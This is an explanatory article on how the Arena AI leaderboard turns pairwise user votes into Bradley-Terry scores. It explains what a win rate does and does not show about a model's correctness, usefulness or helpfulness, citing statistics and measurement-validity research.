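# What a Win Rate in User Votes Measures About an AI Model

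## How votes on pairs of answers become a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by how often people choose one model's answer over another's. The best known is Arena, a website that anyone can use. A visitor types a question or request, called a prompt, and two models answer it side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. Arena calls this comparison a battle. A model's win rate is the share of its battles that it wins, either against one opponent or averaged over a pool of opponents.

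Voters see the names of the two models only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes people cast after learning the names don't affect the ranking, and neither do votes in the Side by Side mode, where visitors pick the two models themselves. Voters are unpaid, bring their own prompts, and can vote as often as they like.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company, and is now called Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue in June 2026 at $100 million. It earns this by selling evaluations, including to the labs that build the models.

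On 22 November 2026, Arena's main board, which covers text conversation, held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Separate boards cover web development, search, documents, images and video. Each has its own votes and its own pool of opponents, so scores can't be compared across boards. For example, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the weekly table of a Chinese technology news site, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,503 on the text board and 1,824 on the web development board in the same week. The agent board, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates to June 2026, uses signals from users' sessions, such as file downloads and retries, instead of votes. The rest of this section is about the text board, which is what people usually mean by "the Arena ranking".

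### From votes to scores

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The pairings are random but uneven: Arena shows new models and leading models more often than others. So it fits a statistical model to all the votes at once. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs, gives every competitor *i* a single number, β_i. If p is the probability that voters choose model *i* over model *j*, then

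log( p / (1 − p) ) = β_i − β_j

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Two models with equal β values have even odds, and the odds move away from even as the difference between the values grows. The fitting procedure finds the β values that make the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena*, a set of slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues for a 2024 machine-learning conference, gives an equivalent description of the results as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts wins.

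Arena then stretches the numbers onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where 400 points stand for odds of ten to one. The result is the Arena score. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected win rate against that opponent is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 2 points gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 50.3%, a gap of 20 gives 52.9%, and a gap of 100 gives 64%. The formula also converts win rates into gaps. If model A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against model B, the fit puts A 100 points above B. If B beats a third model, C, equally often, A is 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared. This prediction assumes that real voters behave as the formula describes, an assumption the next section examines.

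Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,527 means nothing by itself. The formula covers only wins and losses, so a tie is usually counted as half a win for each side. As Arena points out, a tie can come from two strong answers or two weak ones, and this method treats both cases the same.

Here is part of the text board's top ten for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, from the table in IT之家. A few scores on Arena's own page differ by a point. The last column shows the formula's results.

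| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Expected win rate of the top model against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

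So the leader would beat the tenth-placed model in about 54 battles out of 100. Much further down the ranking, Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, has 1,305 points, 222 fewer than the leader, but by the formula it would still win more than one in five battles between them.

The ± figures are confidence intervals, set at the 95% level in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the boards. They cover only the uncertainty from which votes happened to come in. The number of votes roughly determines their width. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the half-width in points is about 681 divided by the square root of the vote count, which gives 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,262 votes. A half-width of 2 points requires around 116,000 votes. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's listing policy, requires at least 1,000 votes for a model to appear, and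 at that number the uncertainty is still about 22 points either way.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Argon by 7 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, which is only approximately true, the real gap is between −4 and +18 points, and Carbon's real win rate against Argon is between 49% and 53%. We therefore can't tell from the votes which model is ahead.

Arena expresses this doubt as a rank spread, the best and worst rank that a model could hold given everyone's intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limit lies above this model's upper limit. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit lies above this model's lower limit. Carbon's lower limit is 1,517, and only Argon (1,525) and Neon (1,522) have upper limits above that, so its spread runs from first to third. Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place, has an upper limit of 1,505, and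 only Carbon and Argon lie wholly above that, so its best rank is third. Arena treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap. On these rounded figures, the rule ties first place with tenth even though the two models' own intervals do not touch, but declaring too many ties is safer than declaring too few.

### What the default board adjusts

Arena filters and reweights the votes before fitting the published score. It keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%) and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It then weights the remaining battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that the models it shows most do not dominate the fit.

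Other corrections sit inside the regression. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through, and since May it has counted those votes. Two biases came with them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. For each bias Arena added a term to the formula:

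log( p / (1 − p) ) = β_i − β_j + γx

Here x records whether the advantage is present and γ is its estimated size. The fit assigns the advantage to γ so that it isn't counted in some model's β. Style control works the same way to remove the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting. The text board appears to use it by default. In August 2025 Arena announced that the search board would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, which implies that the text board had a different default. Users can also select a version of the ranking that gives checked factual accuracy a weight of 25%, but it is not the default.

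These corrections change what the conversion formula predicts. With style control on, a gap of 20 points means that, by Arena's estimate, voters would have chosen the higher model 52.9% of the time if the two answers had been alike in length and formatting. The rate at which they actually chose it may differ.

### Scores that come from predicted votes

Since July 2026, Arena has scored some new models without using human votes on them. It labels these scores AutoEval and updates them once enough people have voted. Until then, the votes come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past battles to predict which answer people prefer. In the procedure Arena describes, the new model answers real prompts from live battles, and the reward model gives a number to its answer and to one that another model gave to the same prompt. The difference between the numbers gives a probability,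 say 0.6, that people would prefer the new model's answer. This probability enters the Bradley-Terry fit as a fractional vote, alongside the human votes on all the other models.

Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring every model that came out later. The AutoEval ranking and the ranking from live votes had a correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. This is good evidence that AutoEval can rank models of widely varying strength, but weaker evidence that it can order the top of the board, where neighbouring models are 7 points apart or closer and are also hard to separate with human votes.

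Even a perfect AutoEval score would only predict how people will vote. If voters tend to favor confidently wrong answers, a reward model trained on their votes will give those answers high scores too.

### What the score is supposed to measure

In slides from 2024, the operators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In the example vote on those slides, the voter also checks whether the answers are correct, marking one as a wrong interpretation and the other as "Correct, well organized" before voting.

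After it became a company, LMArena wrote that the board should show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". That is a narrower claim, since a person can prefer one of two answers and be satisfied with neither. By July 2026 the company itself was distinguishing preference from accuracy. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the standard board "ranks on preference alone" and raises the concern that people will pick an answer full of errors because of how it looks. The company is less careful on the board's public pages, where the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" appears under the title and the FAQ says that more votes make the ranking more reflective of "real-world model performance".

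Preference, satisfaction and performance are different things, and two terms from psychological testing help distinguish them. A construct is the quality a measurement is meant to capture, such as satisfaction or correctness. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading or use of a score. A third term, specific to boards like this one, is the prompt population, which is the set of prompts users bring to the platform, in the proportions in which they bring them.

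People who cite an Arena score tend to treat it as a measure of one of four things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together.

- **Expected satisfaction** is the average degree to which users drawn from some population are pleased with a model's answers. Here it depends on how the reply strikes the person who asked.
- **Correctness** is whether what the answer says is true, or solves the stated problem. The medicines either interact or they do not.
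- **Task usefulness** is how far the answer improves the result of what the user was trying to do, in this case to treat an illness without harm. A true answer that the person misreads scores badly.
- **Helpfulness in the alignment sense** comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. It means serving a person's real and considered interests, honestly and without harm to others, and not only pleasing them now. It might call for sending the person to a pharmacist when all they wanted was a yes.

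A reply can do well on some criteria and badly on others, and a vote does not record which ones the voter had in mind.

For this reason, the Arena score can be called valid only under a particular interpretation. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 7 points above Argon, for example. This gap could be taken to mean that Arena's voters, on Arena's mix of prompts and with its adjustments, would choose Carbon's answer about 51 times in 100. The votes are direct evidence about this, though the intervals leave it unclear which model is ahead. The gap could also be taken to mean that Carbon's answers are more often correct. That interpretation requires evidence that voters notice errors and vote against them, which no number of additional votes can provide.

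## What quantity a win rate estimates

To define exactly what a win rate estimates, imagine a random draw. Pick one voting occasion from all those on the platform. It comes with a voter, v, and the prompt that v typed. Then draw one answer to that prompt from each model, a from model A and b from model B, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The win rate of A against B is the probability that the voter prefers A's answer:

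W(A, B) = Pr( v prefers a to b )

The share of battles against B that A wins in the voting record estimates the probability W(A, B). In the paper accompanying their 2024 slides, Chiang and colleagues call the table of these probabilities for every pair of models the win matrix.

W(A, B) can change even if neither model does, because it depends on everything in the draw. The prompts are whatever visitors type, and the visitors, as Chiang and colleagues expected, are mainly hobbyists and researchers who want to try new models. When people vote also matters. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were probably first-impression judgments, made on reading the answers, before checking or using them. A programmer who waited a day and ran both pieces of code might vote the other way.

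Some people read both answers and leave without voting. If visitors vote mainly when an answer delights or annoys them, the win rate mainly describes those occasions. It also gives each vote equal weight, so people who vote often have more influence. Suppose 900 people vote once each and choose A 40% of the time, while 100 people vote 20 times each and choose A 70% of the time. A wins 1,760 of 2,900 votes, or 61%. If each person counted equally, A's win rate would be 43%. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or 2.7 per user, but that average doesn't show how unevenly people voted.

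### Winning more votes while satisfying people less

A vote shows which of two answers a user preferred, but not how much better it was or whether either was good enough. A win rate therefore does not measure expected satisfaction.

Suppose there were a scale that measured users' satisfaction in points. On 60% of prompts, users find A's answer better than B's by 1 point. On the other 40% they find it worse by 5 points. Everyone votes for the answer they like more, so A wins 60% of the votes. The average difference in satisfaction is

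0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so users are 1.4 points less satisfied with A. A model that is usually a little more pleasant but sometimes fails badly could produce this pattern.

More votes would not reveal the problem. If A were worse by only 1 point on those 40% of prompts, users would cast exactly the same votes, but they would be 0.2 points more satisfied with A on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the order of average satisfaction in every case, even with unlimited votes on every pair of options. Their paper is about training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, which uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena, but the proof applies to any set of options, including models.

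Ranking models by average satisfaction and by win rate gives the same order under some conditions. A user's satisfaction with a model's answer equals the model's average plus a deviation that depends on the user and the prompt. If the deviations are independent from model to model and follow the same distribution for every model, then A's chance of beating B depends only on the gap between their averages and grows with it, so a higher average always brings a higher win rate. (This also requires a mild technical condition that common distributions such as the normal satisfy.) These conditions fail in the example because the differences between A and B are lopsided, with many small gains and fewer large losses. A leaderboard meets the conditions only if its models are all about equally consistent and don't tend to do well or badly on the same prompts.

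Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where the lopsidedness comes from the users. A company runs a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, and it asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most come from high-income families and would rather see something else, but a minority needs the grant to afford college. The majority wins the vote, although showing the information would do more good on average.

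An option's win rate, averaged over all the options, measures its average percentile across users rather than how satisfied they are with it. Its percentile for a given user is the share of the options that the user likes less. A user's least favorite answer therefore gets the same percentile whether it is slightly disappointing or a disaster.

This also has advantages. An average of satisfaction gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Votes also avoid having to decide whether one person's 5 points count as much as another's. But reading a win rate as average satisfaction assumes something about the sizes of people's preferences that the votes don't contain. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the word distortion for the average satisfaction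 a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. The size of this loss for the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback was still an open question when the paper was written, partly because the answer depends on the sizes of preferences as well as their order.

### The same two models under different prompt mixes

Suppose A wins 70% of its battles against B on writing prompts and 40% on coding prompts. If 80% of the prompts are about writing and 20% about coding, A wins

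0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

of all battles. If the shares are the other way round, A wins 46%. A leads whenever writing makes up more than a third of the prompts. Both 64% and 46% are correct win rates, each for its own prompt population, and a company that wants a chatbot only for coding should care about the 40%.

Real models can differ by more than this. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena prompts by topic and compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model at the time, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending movies. The judge was another version of GPT-4 rather than Arena's voters, and the individual figures are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, but sampling error can't explain a range that wide. GPT-4's overall win rate against Llama 2 would therefore depend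 heavily on the mix of topics.

This also means that anyone who can change the prompt mix can change the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, showed this on a public set of about 100,000 votes from 2024, covering 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. They report that this and the two other kinds of manipulation they tried can each lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places. Asking more questions in a model's best language, say Korean, is enough even if every vote is honest.

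### The pool of opponents

A board has to combine a model's win rates against many opponents into one number, and the result depends on who the opponents are. Take three models with these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |
| B | 55% | | 60% | 57.5% |
| C | 10% | 40% | | 25% |

Model B beats both A and C head to head, but A has the higher average win rate because it beats C by a much wider margin than B does. If C were removed from the leaderboard, B would rank ahead of A without any vote changing.

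The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't remove this dependence. With equal numbers of battles for each pair, it puts A about 51 points above B, which predicts that A wins 57% of their battles, but A actually wins 45%. The fit chooses scores that make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, so if all pairs meet equally often, the model with more wins must get the higher score. The scores therefore rank the models by average win rate.

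Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry scores rank models in the same order as the Borda count when pairs come up equally often and votes are plentiful, however much the voters differ. Arena comes close to this case by reweighting battles, since Chiang and colleagues aim for a score in which every pair of models has equal weight. An obscure model near the bottom should therefore count as much in a leader's score as the runner-up does. The corrections for style and position then shift the result somewhat.

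If voters behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the pool of opponents would not affect which of two models ranks higher by win rate. The model with the higher score would have the better win rate against every opponent, and so the better average over any pool. When changing the pool does change the order, either the formula is wrong or there are too few votes to determine it.

Fleisig and colleagues tested how far the ranking of their 55 models can shift. For each model, they found the opponent whose presence helped it most and added ten copies of that opponent with the same results as the original. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, including one that went from 19th to 4th, though rises of one to seven places were more typical. These are worst cases, since the researchers always picked the most helpful opponent and assumed that its copies would perform identically.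 But AI companies release families of similar models, and a family that a competitor beats easily would help that competitor in the same way.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and found that removing a few influential models could reorder much of the rest. In the same data, dropping five well-chosen votes was enough to put a different model first. Some of the reordering probably comes from models that were nearly tied, so a change in rank can accompany a very small change in win rate.

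### Voters who want different things

A fit that gives each model one score treats all votes as if they came from a single typical person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is not included in the fit, such as who the voter is or what standard they apply.

Researchers tested what happens when people vote by different standards. They used a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest of two answers and others the more harmless. They trained one scoring model on each kind of vote and one on both together. Each model then scored a safe and a harmful answer to prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained only on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of the prompts, and the one trained only on harmlessness votes did so on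 4%. The model trained on both did so on 25%, which is not what either group of raters wanted. A leaderboard has the same problem when some voters reward accuracy and others reward charm, and its score doesn't show the mixture.

Even the whole win matrix can hide such a split. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical populations of users who choose among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order from best to worst, and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, rankings vary widely, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model that comes first in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so a leaderboard would show the same order, with a, b and c on top. Everyone in the second population would find their favorite among those three,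 but 40% of people in the first would find only the three models they like least.

This kind of failure can be measured with local stability, a standard from the theory of committee elections. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of people prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, more than the one third allowed, so the list is not stable.

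Haghtalab and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this could happen on Arena. They took the 20 highest-ranked models in a 2025 release of Arena votes and the 20 largest categories of prompts, and treated each category as a group of users whose preferences cluster around that category's own ranking. With tightly clustered groups, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the standard at the top four and top five places. With looser groups it failed at the top five, and with very loose groups it passed everywhere. Because the users were simulated and nobody has measured how tightly real users' preferences cluster, the result shows only that Arena's ranking could leave out a sizable group. The rankings produced by Haghtalab and colleagues' own algorithms passed in every case, but those algorithms need to choose each person's comparisons adaptively and get many votes from the same person. That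 would be difficult with an average of 2.7 votes per user, as in Arena's early data.

### Testing the assumption of one score per model

The Bradley-Terry formula implies that A's and B's results against other opponents determine how often A beats B. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked this against 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected the formula to fail for closely related models, for a reason the economist Gérard Debreu illustrated in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener comparing them focuses on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest.

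Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier k to the formula:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = k (β_i − β_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. A k above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and a rate of 70% becomes 76%.

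| Kind of pair | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

In one of the pairs, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 battles that had a winner. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of 60.3%.

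The pattern held for English prompts alone, after duplicate prompts were removed, and when each model had a separate score for each week. Unrelated models that entered the Arena within two weeks of each other showed no effect, which is evidence against launch timing as the cause. The size of the effect is less certain. Voters call a tie more often between related models (44% of votes for versions, against 35% for unrelated models), and if a tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19. The 2025 data, which have a thirteenth as many votes, point in the same direction, but the evidence for any one kind of pair is weak.

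Similar models probably do well or badly on many of the same prompts, which would explain the result. In terms of the conditions above, their deviations are not independent, so chance affects the comparison less and the better version wins more reliably. A correlation of about 0.47 between the deviations of two versions would produce the multiplier of 1.37, if unrelated models had no correlation at all. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, though, and Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't separate the two explanations.

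Correcting for family ties changes the overall ranking very little. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction moved no model by more than 3 places, and the corrected and uncorrected orders had a correlation of 0.9999. It does matter for the odds between models in the same family, which the ordinary scores put about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale.

This matters more when the gap is larger. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon are 7 points apart. Treating them as two sizes of one generation and applying the multiplier of 1.26 to that gap raises Carbon's expected win rate from 51.0% to 51.3%, which is negligible. At a gap of 100 points, the multiplier would raise the expected win rate from 64% to 67%, which could affect a company's decision about whether a larger model is worth its price.

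### Estimating win rates without the formula

A company can avoid the assumption by showing people only its old and new versions and counting how often the new one wins. In simulations based on their fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 of these direct votes give the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, based on battles with unrelated opponents, stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were used.

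Arena has too few votes to measure every pair's win rate precisely by counting. The 427 models on the text board form 90,951 pairs, so even if Arena had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have had about 100, enough to estimate its win rate to within 10 points either way. Many pairs, such as a model from 2023 and one from 2026, may never have been compared. The formula compensates by using every vote to estimate every score.

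Another approach also shares information but doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that voters prefer one model to another on a given prompt. It defines a model's score as a chosen function of these probabilities, averaged over prompts. One choice of function gives the average win rate over all opponents, which is the Borda count. Another gives the Bradley-Terry scores when the formula holds, and the closest match to them when it doesn't.

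The method first trains a machine-learning model on the votes to predict the outcome for every prompt and every pair of AI models, including pairs that nobody compared on that prompt. It then corrects the predictions by taking the difference between each real vote and its prediction, giving more weight to votes that were unlikely to be collected, and adding the average of these differences to the estimate.

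Frauen and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data, where they knew the true average win rates. With 1,000 samples, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 17% of the time when computed from predictions alone and 94% of the time with the correction. The correction also cut the error in the scores by more than half. Arena's AutoEval scores rest on predicted votes too, so they can have the same kind of error, although these simulations don't show how large it is there.

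In simulations, an estimator that assumed the Bradley-Terry formula was the most accurate when votes followed the formula exactly, but the estimator that didn't assume it did better when votes departed from the formula. Real votes depart from it, though the evidence so far suggests mostly in small ways. On 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models, the new methods gave rankings largely consistent with the one published earlier. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this comparison can't show which method is best.

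Bakshi and colleagues also tried more flexible statistical models, with hundreds of extra parameters, that had to learn from the votes alone which pairs were special. These reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most about 0.02%. Their own correction, which uses six extra parameters and information about which AI models are related, reduced it by about 0.1% on the 2023–24 votes, mostly by predicting ties better.

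None of these methods removes the dependence on who votes. Frauen and colleagues allow the chance that a vote is recorded to depend on the prompt and the models, but assume it does not depend on which answer the person would have chosen. That assumption fails if people who like the longer answer are more likely to vote, and Frauen and colleagues note that their correction cannot remove the resulting bias.

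## What must be assumed to infer correctness, usefulness or helpfulness from a vote

Even exact win rates for every pair of models would show only which answers Arena's visitors prefer. Concluding that the winning model is more often right, or more useful, requires a further assumption about how votes relate to correctness or usefulness.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an imaginary personality test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is almost enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the scores might reflect academic ambition instead. Similarly, sound sampling and a formula that fits are enough to treat an Arena score as a prediction of votes. Treating it as a measure of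 correctness also requires ruling out other explanations, because length, a confident tone or charm could produce the same votes.

### Writing out the argument

Educational testers often treat a score as the first step of an argument. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, asked anyone who interprets a score to write out the inferences that lead from it to the conclusion, along with the assumptions behind them. Kane called this the interpretive argument. The validity argument is an evaluation of the evidence for those assumptions, especially the most doubtful ones. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity comes in degrees and that new findings can raise or lower it.

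Kane complained that testers had detailed rules for collecting evidence and almost none for deciding which evidence to collect. Similarly, collecting nine million votes can make a win rate precise without showing that votes are evidence of correctness, usefulness or helpfulness.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carried this account over to machine learning. They write the structure as

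M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the added assumptions and I the inference. Their procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then cut the claim back to what survives. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the original method, models scored 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrowed the claim from error rates to rankings. This is mildly encouraging for Arena, which also offers only an order. But the ImageNet order survived a move between two tests that both compared a model's output with a label. Moving from votes to correctness changes what counts as success.

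Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't, and argue that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what was measured. A win rate on Arena and the share of right answers on a fixed list of questions are both criteria, while helpfulness is a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, another construct. A researcher who measures it by income alone assumes that wealth, education and occupation add nothing, even if they never say so.

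Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that researchers should turn a loose everyday concept into an explicit definition before they choose an instrument and take readings. They find that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the definition. Arena has a loose concept, that one answer is "better", and an instrument, a set of four buttons, but it leaves each voter to define "better".

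*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) relays the objection that the argument-based account covers so much, including the ethical consequences of using a score, that it becomes hard to tell where anyone has established validity. Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's narrower rival account, a test measures a quality only if differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. For Arena, experiments can test this by correcting a wrong answer, changing nothing else, and checking whether more people vote for it. A positive result wouldn't show what else causes votes, a question that is easier to keep in mind under the argument-based account.

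### From one vote to "the better model"

| Conclusion | What it assumes beyond the line before |
|---|---|
| This voter judged A's answer better | The voter read both answers and responded to them |
| Arena's voters usually prefer A's answers to B's | The recorded votes fairly represent those voters and their prompts |
| Voters prefer A overall | One score per model can stand for many voters and opponents |
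| A's answers are more correct, more useful or more helpful | Preference follows that quality, and nothing else that sways voters favours A |
| A is the better model for some purpose | The purpose resembles what people do on Arena |

Anonymity supports the first line because, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, people who don't know which models they are comparing can't judge them by reputation. The second and third lines are the statistical problems of sampling and averaging. Only the fourth line depends on whether we are inferring correctness, usefulness or helpfulness, and each requires a different assumption.

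Separate evidence for each line is not enough. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that two well-supported inferences can fail to combine. One study might find that professional programmers vote for code that runs, and another that running code saves students time. Even if both were sound, together they wouldn't show that Arena's visitors vote for code that saves them time, because the people and the outcome differ between the studies. Reynolds would check five things wherever two inferences are combined: the object under study, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Legal-research software is a real example of such a gap. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

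### Correctness: voters must be able to check, and must do it

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which show only in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased.

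A reader can see a chatbot answer's search qualities at once, such as its length, tone and layout and whether it addresses the question. The reader learns its experience qualities, such as whether a recipe works or a program runs, by trying it. The reader may never learn its credence qualities, such as whether a summary of tax law is right. Votes based on first impressions can reflect search qualities directly, but the other two only through voters' guesses.

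Which category an answer falls into depends on the voter as much as on the answer. A tax lawyer can spot a misstated tax rule, and anyone can run code before voting. Inferring correctness from a vote therefore requires assuming that voters have the knowledge or tools to check the answer and that they bother to do so. The second assumption is more doubtful for unpaid visitors with little at stake. Nelson's tuna buyer can avoid a brand after trying it, but an Arena visitor who discovers a bug the next day has already voted and may not remember which anonymous battle the code came from.

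Darby and Karni studied credence qualities because they were interested in fraud. A mechanic who diagnoses the fault and sells the repair can recommend work the car doesn't need. A chatbot is in a similar position, though without any intent to deceive, because it supplies both the answer and the explanation that makes the answer look right.

Voters don't have to catch every mistake for the ranking to follow correctness. Say that A and B answer a large set of maths questions. Only A is right on 9% of them, only B is right on 14%, and on the other 77% they are both right or both wrong. When one answer is right, suppose voters pick it 74% of the time, which is what Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found for Arena's maths prompts. Otherwise they split evenly. A's win rate is then

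0.09 × 74% + 0.14 × 26% + 0.77 × 50% = 48.8%

B, the more accurate model, comes out slightly ahead. Careless voters shrink B's lead, but they don't reverse it.

If A now gets a more attractive layout and wins 55% of the battles in which the two answers are equally right or wrong, its overall win rate rises to about 53%, and the less accurate model leads. Winning 51.6% of those battles would be enough for a tie. Inferring correctness from votes therefore requires that voters spot the right answer more often than chance, and that everything else that sways them be nearly equal between the models. People who cite a ranking as evidence of accuracy rarely mention the second requirement, which is harder to meet when the leading models are almost equally accurate. Style control helps correct for length and formatting, but not for tone or confidence.

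### Task usefulness: reading must predict using

A cover letter is useful if it helps the applicant get an interview, and a study plan is useful if it helps the student learn more. To treat a vote as evidence of usefulness, we have to assume that how good an answer seems when someone reads it predicts what happens when someone acts on it.

Fluent writing can break the connection between a vote and an answer's correctness, usefulness or helpfulness. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that, even in a trial, AI can raise people's scores through superficial fluency or length without improving the skill being measured. If that can happen when people do the task, a vote based on reading an answer is more exposed to it.

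Usefulness also depends on how well the person would have done without the answer. Both study plans in a battle may help a student less than the textbook would, and a voter can report this with the "both are bad" button only if they notice it.

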